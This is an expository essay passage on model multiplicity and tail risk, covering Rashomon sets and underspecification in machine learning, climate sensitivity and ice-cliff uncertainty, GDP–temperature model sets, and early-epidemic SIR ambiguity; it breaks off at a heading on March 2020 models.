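Experiments support the earlier point that a larger Rashomon set can contain less disagreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the data, but those networks disagreed more.

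### When conditions change

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe disagreement on data like the training data, but tail risk depends more on how models behave on different data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this problem from a flaw in the data. For instance, one skin-cancer network relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped predict the labels, retraining would tend to produce the same defect each time. An underspecified procedure instead produces models with different defects, and the standard held-out test cannot reveal which defect each model has.

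In their experiments, the researchers repeat the same training with different random seeds, check that the resulting models match on the standard test, and then give them a harder one. For example, they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. They then tested the networks on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than the smaller sample (287 cases against 3,712) would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies about equally well, but their calibration differed markedly on the new camera.

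In the larger vision test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. A bigger classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, was more accurate throughout, but its copies' scores still spread out on some of the distortions.

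Simple models have the same problem. The researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different variants from groups of closely correlated ones. The scores performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants, and the correlation between a score's rank in the two groups was only 0.135. Picking the best score on the British data would therefore have done little to find a good one for non-British participants.

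In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

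McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. A model that uses it will label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies differed mostly on sentences that shared words in this way, and were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of the test. An analyst who had chosen a different set of hard questions might therefore have concluded that the copies were interchangeable.

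*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 copies, those that relied on shared words and those that used grammar lay in separate basins of the loss function, with higher loss in between. Dropout sampling starts from one trained network, so it could miss the other kind entirely.

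Some differences between training runs are only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the underlying error rate was 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues had the same problem with photographs of skin conditions. Only one of the four skin types they checked showed more variation between models than chance would readily explain, and the evidence for that one was modest (p = 0.03). Noise cannot account for a range from 0% to 66%, but these networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and current systems may not show gaps that large.

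### Work from 2025 and 2026

In the experiments above, the models had similar average scores but did not behave identically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, removed that difference. They trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A verification program worked out every situation that each taxi could reach and what it would do there. It found 82 networks that behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. The researchers then took five of them and increased the number of jobs:

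| Driver | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Even with ten jobs, an optimal driver always completed them all. With seven jobs, voting did clearly better than picking a network at random, but it failed with eight, where one of the networks sometimes succeeded. Gross and colleagues also considered a driver that may take any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. Combining those actions in the right way always completes all ten jobs, but finding that way required an exact model of the ten-job task, and someone assessing an unprecedented disaster has no comparable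 model.

A more optimistic result comes from Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They prove that a Rashomon set is stable when the data change slightly. Let $D$ be the old distribution of inputs and $D'$ the new one, and suppose that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For a loss between 0 and 1, if

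$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, D') \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8},$$

then every model within $\epsilon/2$ of the best on the old data is within $\epsilon$ of the best on the new data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The permitted change is very small. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the divergence can be at most 0.00005. If a share $q$ of the new data are inputs of a kind never seen before and the rest follow the old distribution, the divergence is $-\log(1-q)$, or about $q$ when $q$ is small. The guarantee then covers at most one such input in every 20,000. It also compares each model only with the best one available, so all of them could get worse together, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

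Research has mostly focused on questions other than how models in a Rashomon set differ in robustness to new conditions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that only about 24% covered forms of multiplicity other than conflicting predictions or explanations, and differences in robustness are just one of those other forms. Parikh lists as an open question which models in a Rashomon set will hold up when the data change, and whether anyone can identify them before using them.

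### Whether having many good models is useful

Rudin and colleagues think the Rashomon effect is mostly good news. If many complex models perform well, and each has a simple model close to it, some simple models are likely to perform well too. On the credit data, a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, comparable to the neural network and the boosted trees. Simple models are easier to check, and once the whole set of well-performing models is available, a user can filter it for other properties such as fairness between groups.

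Hsu and colleagues also describe a security benefit. When an attacker finds inputs that fool one model, its owner can switch to an equally accurate model that handles them correctly. But releasing many different models makes it easier to reconstruct the training data. A more basic limitation for tail risk is that someone has to notice the failure before switching, and a catastrophe may leave no chance to do so.

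The opposing view focuses on the person whose case the model decides, such as a rejected job applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that such arbitrariness conflicts with the European Union's AI Act, which in their reading requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. They propose that providers retrain their models, measure how much the versions disagree about each person, and pass this information to the organisations that use the system. They also read the Act as covering only foreseeable uses, so the proposal would not reveal disagreement under conditions that nobody foresaw.

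The amount of arbitrariness varies from case to case. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) analyzed data on 17,542 releases to study a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They found many models with similar accuracy and different coefficients, but the models agreed about individual prisoners much more often than they would in the worst case. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving the prisoner the lowest risk score that any of them assigns. This rule protects the individual from an arbitrary high score, but it would be reckless to apply it to catastrophes, because it would always select the lowest estimate of the risk.

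The two camps largely agree on the facts, but Rudin's user has a reason for choosing one model over another, and the rejected applicant complains that nobody had such a reason. For tail risk, the reason has to bear on conditions outside the data. Some knowledge of the subject does, but fairness between groups in the training data does not. Singh and Castillo, for example, required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score. Such a constraint also applies to prisoners unlike any in the data, so if it is true, it can reduce the models' disagreement about them.

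### Making the models agree

Another response is to edit the models' predictions until they agree. Roth and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that works because, if two models differ substantially over a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group and can be corrected. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) developed a practical version in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Their program finds the two models that disagree most and collects the held-out cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It then takes the model that fits the known outcomes worse and moves its predictions towards those outcomes and the average of all the models.

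Suppose one model predicts a 60% chance of an event in each of 100 held-out cases, another predicts 20%, and the event occurred in 25 of them. The mean squared error is 0.31 for the first model and 0.19 for the second, so the program lowers the first model's predictions. It makes the same correction to that model's predictions for new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction, then moves on to the next pair.

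Two more steps handle errors that this procedure misses. One corrects a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low near a new case, and the other changes a label when the good models' predictions consistently differ from it. The second step is risky where rare events matter, because a real disaster that no model predicted would look like a wrong label.

Across several data sets, pairwise reconciliation often brought disagreement between models close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. Haghighat and colleagues note that the method cannot find an error that all the models share, because the models then don't disagree. It also assumes that the held-out cases and the new ones come from the same distribution, so these results are not evidence that reconciled models would do better on cases from a different distribution.

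The two retinal networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, so reconciling them on those cameras would probably have changed little, and their differences on the fifth camera would have remained. A few hundred labelled photographs from the fifth camera could have shown which network to correct. No such labels exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and agreement between models on ordinary cases is weak evidence that they are right about it.

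## Climate models and estimates of climate damage

Much of a climate model consists of physical laws, such as conservation of energy, that will still hold on a warmer planet. Climate scientists therefore have better grounds for extrapolating than someone with a hundred neural networks that fit the same photographs. Even so, they have disagreed for decades about how much the planet will warm, and economists disagree far more about how much the warming will cost.

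### How feedback produces a long tail

The standard measure of warming is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed doubled. In 1979 a panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013.

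Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, in ways that are hard to predict.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed what these feedbacks do to the uncertainty. Let $\Delta R$ be the extra energy from a doubling, and let $\lambda_0$ convert energy into degrees when there is no feedback, so that $S_0 = \lambda_0 \Delta R$ is the basic 1.2 °C. If each degree of warming adds a further amount of energy $C$, the final warming $S$ has to satisfy

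$$S = \lambda_0(\Delta R + C S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{S_0}{1-f}, \quad f = \lambda_0 C.$$

The feedback factor $f$ is the fraction of the final warming that comes from feedback. Roe and Baker used an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which were typical of climate models at the time. Equal steps in $f$ then give very unequal steps in temperature:

| Feedback factor $f$ | Distance from the average | Climate sensitivity |
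|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2 standard deviations below | 2.0 °C |
| 0.52 | 1 below | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | Average | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | 1 above | 5.5 °C |
| 0.91 | 2 above | 13.3 °C |

The individual feedbacks sum to $f$, but together they add more warming than the sum of what each would add alone. Roe and Baker quote estimates from one group of models of 0.31 for water vapour (combined with changes in how fast the air cools with height), 0.22 for clouds, and 0.09 for snow and ice. Alone, these would add about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 °C to the basic 1.2 °C, but together they add 2.0 °C. The cloud estimate was the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the errors are independent, clouds account for almost 90% of the variance in $f$.

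Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of $S$. If $f$ has a normal distribution with an average of 0.65, the probabilities are as follows:

| Standard deviation of $f$ | Chance that $S$ is 4.5–8 °C | Chance that $S$ is above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | Under 0.01% |

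Going from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the middle column unchanged, as Roe and Baker emphasised, but it cuts the chance of anything worse by a factor of seven. Another halving shrinks the middle column too. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) argued in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* that Roe and Baker's own assumptions do not support their pessimism. The table supports this argument for the extreme tail.

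When $s$ is very large, the chance that $S$ exceeds $s$ is roughly proportional to $1/s$. (This leaves aside values of $f$ of 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming and which Roe and Baker call unphysical.) In extreme value theory, this is $\xi = 1$, the point at which the mean becomes infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about unlimited expected losses starts from tails of this kind. But the $1/s$ tail exists only because the normal curve assigns some probability to values of $f$ just below 1, an assumption that is hard to check. Cutting the curve off at $f = 0.85$ would remove only the top 6% of the distribution of $f$, but it would rule out any sensitivity above 8 °C.

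### Why past warming is weak evidence against high sensitivity

The planet has already warmed by about 1.5 °C, which might seem enough to settle the question. Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback*, set out the usual energy accounts. The planet's energy imbalance $N$ is the energy coming in minus the energy going out. It equals the forcing $F$, which is the extra energy due to changes in the atmosphere, plus a response that grows with the warming $T$:

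$$N = F + \lambda T.$$

Here $\lambda$ is negative, because a warmer planet sends more energy back to space. In equilibrium $N$ is zero, so the sensitivity is $-F_{2\times}/\lambda$, where $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solving the first equation for $\lambda$ and substituting gives

$$S = \frac{F_{2\times}\,T}{F - N}.$$

*Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) gives an observed energy imbalance of 1.0 ± 0.2 watts per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide contributes about 3.9. If the forcing so far is 2.7 watts per square metre, the climate sensitivity is 3.4 °C. The sensitivity falls to 2.3 °C if the forcing is 3.5 and rises to 5.9 °C if it is 2.0. This calculation has the same problem as Roe and Baker's formula, because the denominator, which is the forcing minus the imbalance, may be small.

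Aerosols are the main reason that $F$ is so uncertain. These fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and nobody measured them well for most of the past century. If they have cancelled much of the greenhouse forcing, a small net forcing has produced 1.5 °C of warming and the climate must be very sensitive. The ocean is still absorbing heat, so the warming from past emissions is not yet complete. Raising $N$ from 1.0 to 1.2 in the lowest-forcing case increases the estimated sensitivity from 5.9 to 7.3 °C.

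The value of $\lambda$ may also change over time. The tropical Pacific has warmed in a pattern that resembles La Niña, the phase in which its eastern half is unusually cool, and many studies associate this pattern with stronger stabilising feedbacks. If the pattern fades, future warming will be greater than estimates based on past warming. Researchers usually estimate this "pattern effect" by running an atmospheric model with observed sea temperatures but pre-industrial air, and then calculating $\lambda$ over successive 30-year windows. Gyuleva and colleagues tested the method using sea temperatures from a full simulation with the same model, for which they already knew $\lambda$, and the method did not recover the known value. In a 4,000-year simulation with no forcing, they also found that trends in $\lambda$ over less than about a century were indistinguishable from statistical noise.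 Satellite measurements of $N$ go back only to 2001, so they cover much less than a century.

### Combining several lines of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined the warming record with two other kinds of evidence, which were knowledge of the individual feedback processes and reconstructions of ancient climates. They used Bayes' rule. If the three bodies of evidence $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are independent, their likelihoods multiply:

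$$p(S \mid E_1,E_2,E_3) \propto p(S)\,p(E_1 \mid S)\,p(E_2 \mid S)\,p(E_3 \mid S).$$

Suppose three independent bodies of evidence are each three times as probable if climate sensitivity is 3 °C as if it is 6 °C. Together they favour 3 °C by 27 to 1, though none is decisive alone.

The strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C came from the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, because a very sensitive planet would have cooled more than the Earth did. All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C. The main calculation gave a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its own "likely" range to 2.5–4 °C. Roe and Baker had predicted in 2007 that the next IPCC range would be much the same as the last. They were right about the 2013 report,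 but the same prediction would have been wrong for the 2021 report. Like plate motion at Tohoku, the ice age provided information that would have taken a very long time to get from thermometer records.

The multiplication assumes that the three lines of evidence are independent, but climate models help to interpret all three, so an error common to the models could push all three estimates in the same direction. Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions to allow for such problems, which widened the 90% range to as much as 2.0–5.7 °C. They advise more caution about the 90% ranges than about the two-thirds range. The ice-age evidence also has its own pattern effect. According to *Climate Sensitivity*, by the blogger justdean, Cooper and colleagues corrected for it in 2024 and obtained a range of 2.1–4.1 °C.

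### Hot models and the satellite record

Modelling centres periodically run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results. In the sixth round, known as CMIP6, the models' climate sensitivities ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and a sizeable minority were above 4.5 °C. Several of these "hot" models also simulated too much warming over recent decades. Earlier IPCC reports had generally treated the spread of the models as a guide to the range of future warming, with each model counting equally. The 2021 report instead adjusted its temperature projections to agree with observed warming and with its assessed range of sensitivity. It still made some use of the hot models, because they help to describe what unlikely but severe warming would be like.

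This was a sensible way to narrow the set of acceptable models, because it used evidence that the models' average performance does not capture. But aerosols and the ocean's delayed response affect observed warming more than they affect other lines of evidence, so the adjustment is more convincing for the middle of the range than for its upper end.

Since then, researchers have focused on Earth's energy imbalance, which has grown faster than most models predicted. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* compares an observed increase of 0.45 ± 0.18 watts per square metre per decade with about 0.1 in a simple energy-balance calculation. In 2025 Myhre and colleagues checked 37 climate models against the satellite data. CICERO's *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* explains that the models with low sensitivity reproduced the trends in absorbed sunlight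 and outgoing heat less well, which makes the lower half of the IPCC range less likely.

Other researchers read the same satellite record differently. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) found that models with moderate climate sensitivity best match the size of Earth's energy imbalance, and that most models underestimate its trend (*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*). In a second 2026 study, Gyuleva and colleagues graded models on recent trends in both temperature and energy imbalance. Gyuleva expects 25% more warming for a given path of emissions, as IntelliNews reported in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*.

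The choice of what to score therefore changes which models look best. Rewarding models for matching the trend is also risky. Yukimoto and colleagues found that 15 current models underestimated the sunlight the Earth absorbed, especially from 2010 to 2024, and concluded that the models lack some process, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*. If the missing process has little to do with sensitivity, a hot model could come closest to the observed trend for the wrong reason. The recent work is fairly good evidence against a very low sensitivity, but it does not yet give a reliable probability for a very high one.

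### Ice cliffs

A sensitivity estimate assumes that feedbacks change smoothly with temperature. Some parts of the climate system may have thresholds instead, and one has been proposed for the Antarctic ice sheet. Floating ice shelves hold back much of the ice on land. If warming destroys a shelf, it can leave an ice cliff at the edge of the sea, and a cliff more than about 90 metres above the water may collapse under its own weight. Where the ground slopes downwards inland, each collapse exposes a taller cliff, so the retreat could sustain itself.

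In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the collapse of ice cliffs to an ice-sheet model and adjusted the model to match high sea levels in two warm periods of the distant past. In their simulations, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 and by more than 15 metres by 2500 if emissions continued unabated. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the simulations in 2019 and found that cliff collapse wasn't needed to reproduce Antarctic ice loss in either warm period or from 1992 to 2017. Without cliff collapse, the 95th percentile of Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was below 43 centimetres, whereas the most likely value with it was 45 centimetres under very high emissions.

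Both versions of the model fit the available record, and nobody has observed a self-sustaining collapse of this kind in modern times. The rate of collapse resembles the unidentifiable parameter $\varphi$ described at the start, since it has little or no effect on the past ice loss that scientists can measure. Laboratory work on the strength of ice and observations of individual glaciers can narrow the possibilities, but more years of data on ordinary melting cannot. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but gave no probability for it.

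### What 800 models imply about national income

Economists need a relation between temperature and income to estimate the economic loss from warming. One method compares hot and cool years within the same country. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used it in 2012 and found that hot years reduce growth in poor countries. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel fitted a curve in which growth is highest at an average temperature of 13 °C, and projected that unabated warming would reduce world income by 23% by 2100.

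Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, examined how far such results depend on the form of the model. They used Burke's data, which cover 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 and contain 6,584 observations of a country in a year. Economic theory left four choices open:

- **Temperature and rainfall:** the model could leave each of them out, or include it as a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic or a flexible curve (25 combinations).
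- **Persistence:** weather could affect either the level of gross domestic product (GDP) or its growth, with or without three years of delayed effects (4 options).
- **Shocks common to many countries:** the model could adjust for each year worldwide or for each year within each region (2 options).
- **Separate trends for each country:** none, linear, quadratic or cubic (4 options).

Together these make 800 models. Newell and colleagues tested each one on held-out data in three ways. They fitted it to about 20 years and predicted the next five, fitted it to later years and predicted the preceding five, and predicted random fifths of the data from the rest. They then applied the model confidence set procedure, which repeatedly removes the worst model until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable at the 95% level. The three tests left 60, 53 and 32 models, respectively. These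 sets resemble Rashomon sets, except that a statistical test determines the tolerance.

Temperature made almost no difference to predictive accuracy. In the first test, models without country trends had a typical error of between 0.050 and 0.054, compared with a standard deviation of 0.060 for growth. Altering the temperature curve or removing temperature changed the error by less than 1%. This is unsurprising, because a straight-line effect of temperature explained only 0.03% of the variation in growth. The first two tests rejected models with country-specific trends, and all three rejected Burke's preferred model. That model had overfitted the past, and its error of 0.061 in the first test was slightly larger than the error from simply predicting average growth.

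Newell and colleagues then used the surviving models to project the effect of 4.3 °C of warming on world GDP in 2100:

| Surviving models | 95% range of effect on GDP in 2100 | Standard deviation due to choice of model | Standard deviation due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature affects growth | −84% to +359% | 83% of GDP | 122% of GDP |
| Temperature affects the level of GDP | −8.5% to +1.8% | 2.3% of GDP | 1.9% of GDP |

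The standard deviations cover only the models with curved temperature effects. The ranges include both sampling error and differences between models. Without sampling error, the models' best estimates ran from −80% to +59%, and the growth models produced both extremes.

Small changes to a growth model can reverse its conclusion. Removing the country trends from Burke's model turned the 23% loss into a 12% gain. Dropping about 4% of the observations, which Newell and colleagues had to do to test delayed effects, raised the loss to 49%. Much of this instability comes from differences in the estimated temperature at which growth peaks. Countries with average temperatures between 10 and 15 °C produced 58% of world GDP in 2010, and the United States, Japan and China all averaged about 14 °C. Warming harms all three from the start if growth peaks at 13 °C, but they gain from the first degree or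 so if it peaks at 15.4 °C, as in another of the models.

### Why growth effects compound

The two kinds of model can look almost identical in a single hot year. Let $Y_t$ be GDP in year $t$ and $g(T_t)$ the effect of that year's temperature. Leaving out the other terms, the models are

$$\text{levels: } \ln Y_t = g(T_t), \qquad \text{growth: } \ln Y_t - \ln Y_{t-1} = g(T_t).$$

In a levels model, a hot year reduces output and a normal year restores it. In a growth model the loss is permanent, and another hot year adds to it. Suppose each degree of warmth costs 0.5% of output in the year it occurs, and the climate warms steadily by 3 °C over 80 years. The final loss depends on how much of the accumulated damage a country recovers from each year:

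| Share of accumulated loss recovered each year | Loss of GDP after 80 years |
|---|---|
| None (growth model) | 46% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 10% | 12% |
| All (levels model) | 1.5% |

Compounding also explains why the range from −84% to +359% is lopsided. A loss of 84% divides GDP by about six, and a gain of 359% multiplies it by nearly five. Over the 90 years from 2010, these changes correspond to average growth 2.0 percentage points a year slower or 1.7 points faster, so the uncertainty about growth rates is roughly symmetric.

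Newell and colleagues prefer levels models, although their tests could not rule out growth models. Levels models made up most of the confidence sets. In growth models with delayed effects, the harm from a hot year was followed by a rebound of about the same size, as would happen if the loss of output were temporary. Studies of crops and workers also mostly find effects on the amount produced. The growth models' range of estimates seems implausibly wide, given that agriculture accounts for only a few percent of world income and services for about two-thirds.

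The argument for growth effects is that one bad year could harm later ones in several ways. Poorer households save less, so a country builds less capital, and governments may invest less in institutions. Burke and colleagues also suggest that heat impairs thinking and so slows technological progress. Newell and colleagues find these mechanisms plausible but note that they have little empirical support. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dell and colleagues found effects on growth lasting at least ten years, and that newer studies increasingly find persistent but not permanent effects.

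The rebound is good evidence against fully permanent damage, but it doesn't rule out partial persistence. The estimated total effect on growth is too imprecise to distinguish zero from a small lasting loss, which would matter a great deal after 80 years. Intermediate models therefore seem the most reasonable choice for now. A pure levels model narrows the projected range enormously without a comparable improvement in fit, so the extra confidence comes mostly from the argument about mechanisms.

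### Narrower ranges and a retraction

Two recent studies of the United States illustrate how much the reported range depends on how researchers combine earlier work. In *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Shirley and Swanson (2025) collected estimates published since 2016 and represented each by a heavy-tailed probability distribution. They then combined a weighted average of these distributions with temperature forecasts. They estimate that warming after 2024 will leave GDP in 2100 an average of 4% lower than it would otherwise be, with a 5% chance of a loss of at least 21% and a 5% chance of a gain of at least 6%.

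To find the source of the disagreement, Kopits and colleagues reran several published models with the same assumptions about population, economic growth, emissions and climate. The central versions of the models with some persistence gave losses of 0.4% to 3.4% of American GDP by 2100, a lower and narrower range than in the original publications, so some of the published disagreement came from different inputs. They also confirmed that the projected loss falls sharply if growth effects are even slightly less than permanent.

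The narrow range is consistent with the Budget Office's wide one because it covers only central estimates, which leaves out most of the statistical uncertainty within each model. Kopits and colleagues also left out studies whose methods did not suit their framework, including one by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig that relates GDP to global temperature and finds large losses. Even within the narrow range, the largest estimated loss is more than eight times the smallest.

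A prominent 2024 estimate was much higher. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used data on regions within countries to project, in *Nature*, that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without climate change. According to Retraction Watch (2025), their method implied a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. Central banks had adopted the paper for their climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

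Critics then found that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong exchange rates, which created a false jump in the data when a different source took over in 2000. Removing Uzbekistan brought the estimate for 2100 close to the earlier literature. Neighbouring regions also tend to prosper and decline together, so their data contain less independent information than the number of regions suggests. In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

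Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, added a control for trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz replied that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions with linked economies. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version, as the institute announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The original estimate is therefore no longer a sound basis for policy. The revised analysis had not been peer reviewed at the time, and it needs to be before policy can rely on it.

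Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think the problems with estimating climate damage extend beyond errors in individual papers. The effect of climate on an economy varies between places and changes as countries grow richer and adapt. There are too few data to estimate all this variation, so every model has to assume some of it away. Economic disasters and miracles can then have an outsized influence on the results. Curtin and Burgess think these problems can't be reduced, though they do not deny that carbon emissions cause harm. Their argument applies most strongly to models of total GDP. Studies of crops, deaths or energy use can identify particular effects more clearly, but they leave out effects that nobody has studied.

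None of these GDP models covers the whole tail. Researchers fit them to ordinary variation in the weather, then apply them to a planet several degrees warmer. Newell and colleagues point out that other researchers have assumed catastrophic climate damages of tens of percent of GDP, and that the historical data contain no such damages. The lower limit of −8.5% for levels models is therefore not a worst case for climate change. For example, it excludes the flooding that would follow a collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs, and an analyst who wants to include that flooding has to take its probability and cost from other evidence.

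## Epidemic models and the frequency of pandemics

Epidemiologists largely agree on the basic equations for the spread of an infection, whereas economists disagree about the formula that links temperature to income. But early in an epidemic, the same equations can match the recorded deaths with very different numbers of infections, which imply very different final death tolls.

### Why early deaths fit both mild and severe epidemics

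The standard starting point is the SIR model, which divides a population into the shares who are susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$), and recovered or dead ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person infects per day while everyone is susceptible, and $1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period in days. Their product, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. The epidemic grows as long as $R_0 S$ is above 1, so it peaks once enough people are immune.

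At the start $S$ is close to 1, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $r = \beta - \gamma$. Let $C_0$ be the share of the population infected by day zero, $N$ the size of the population, $\psi$ the delay from infection to death, and IFR the infection fatality rate, which is the share of infections that end in death. Cumulative deaths are then approximately

$$D(t) \approx N \cdot \mathrm{IFR} \cdot C_0\, e^{r(t-\psi)}.$$

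On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives the growth rate, but its height gives only the product of IFR and $C_0$. Ten times as many infections, each a tenth as deadly, would produce the same line.

Suppose a country of 67 million people has just recorded its 100th death. $R_0$ is 2.25, the infectious period is 4.5 days, death follows infection after 17 days, and nobody changes their behaviour. The SIR equations then give:

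| | IFR of 0.9% | IFR of 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Share infected on the day of the 100th death | 1.8% | 15% |
| Deaths 10 days later | 1,600 | 1,550 |
| Deaths 17 days later | 11,000 | 8,900 |
| Final deaths | 515,000 | 51,500 |

After ten days the two death counts differ by only 3%, which ordinary reporting delays could hide. The counts separate clearly only when the milder epidemic starts to run out of susceptible people. Starting about eight days earlier is enough to give the milder epidemic ten times as many infections, so knowing roughly when the virus arrived is not enough to tell the two apart.

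Hospital admissions, like deaths, come from severe cases and provide little information about how many mild cases there are. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found several scenarios that gave realistic numbers of both deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people.

### Oxford and Imperial in March 2020

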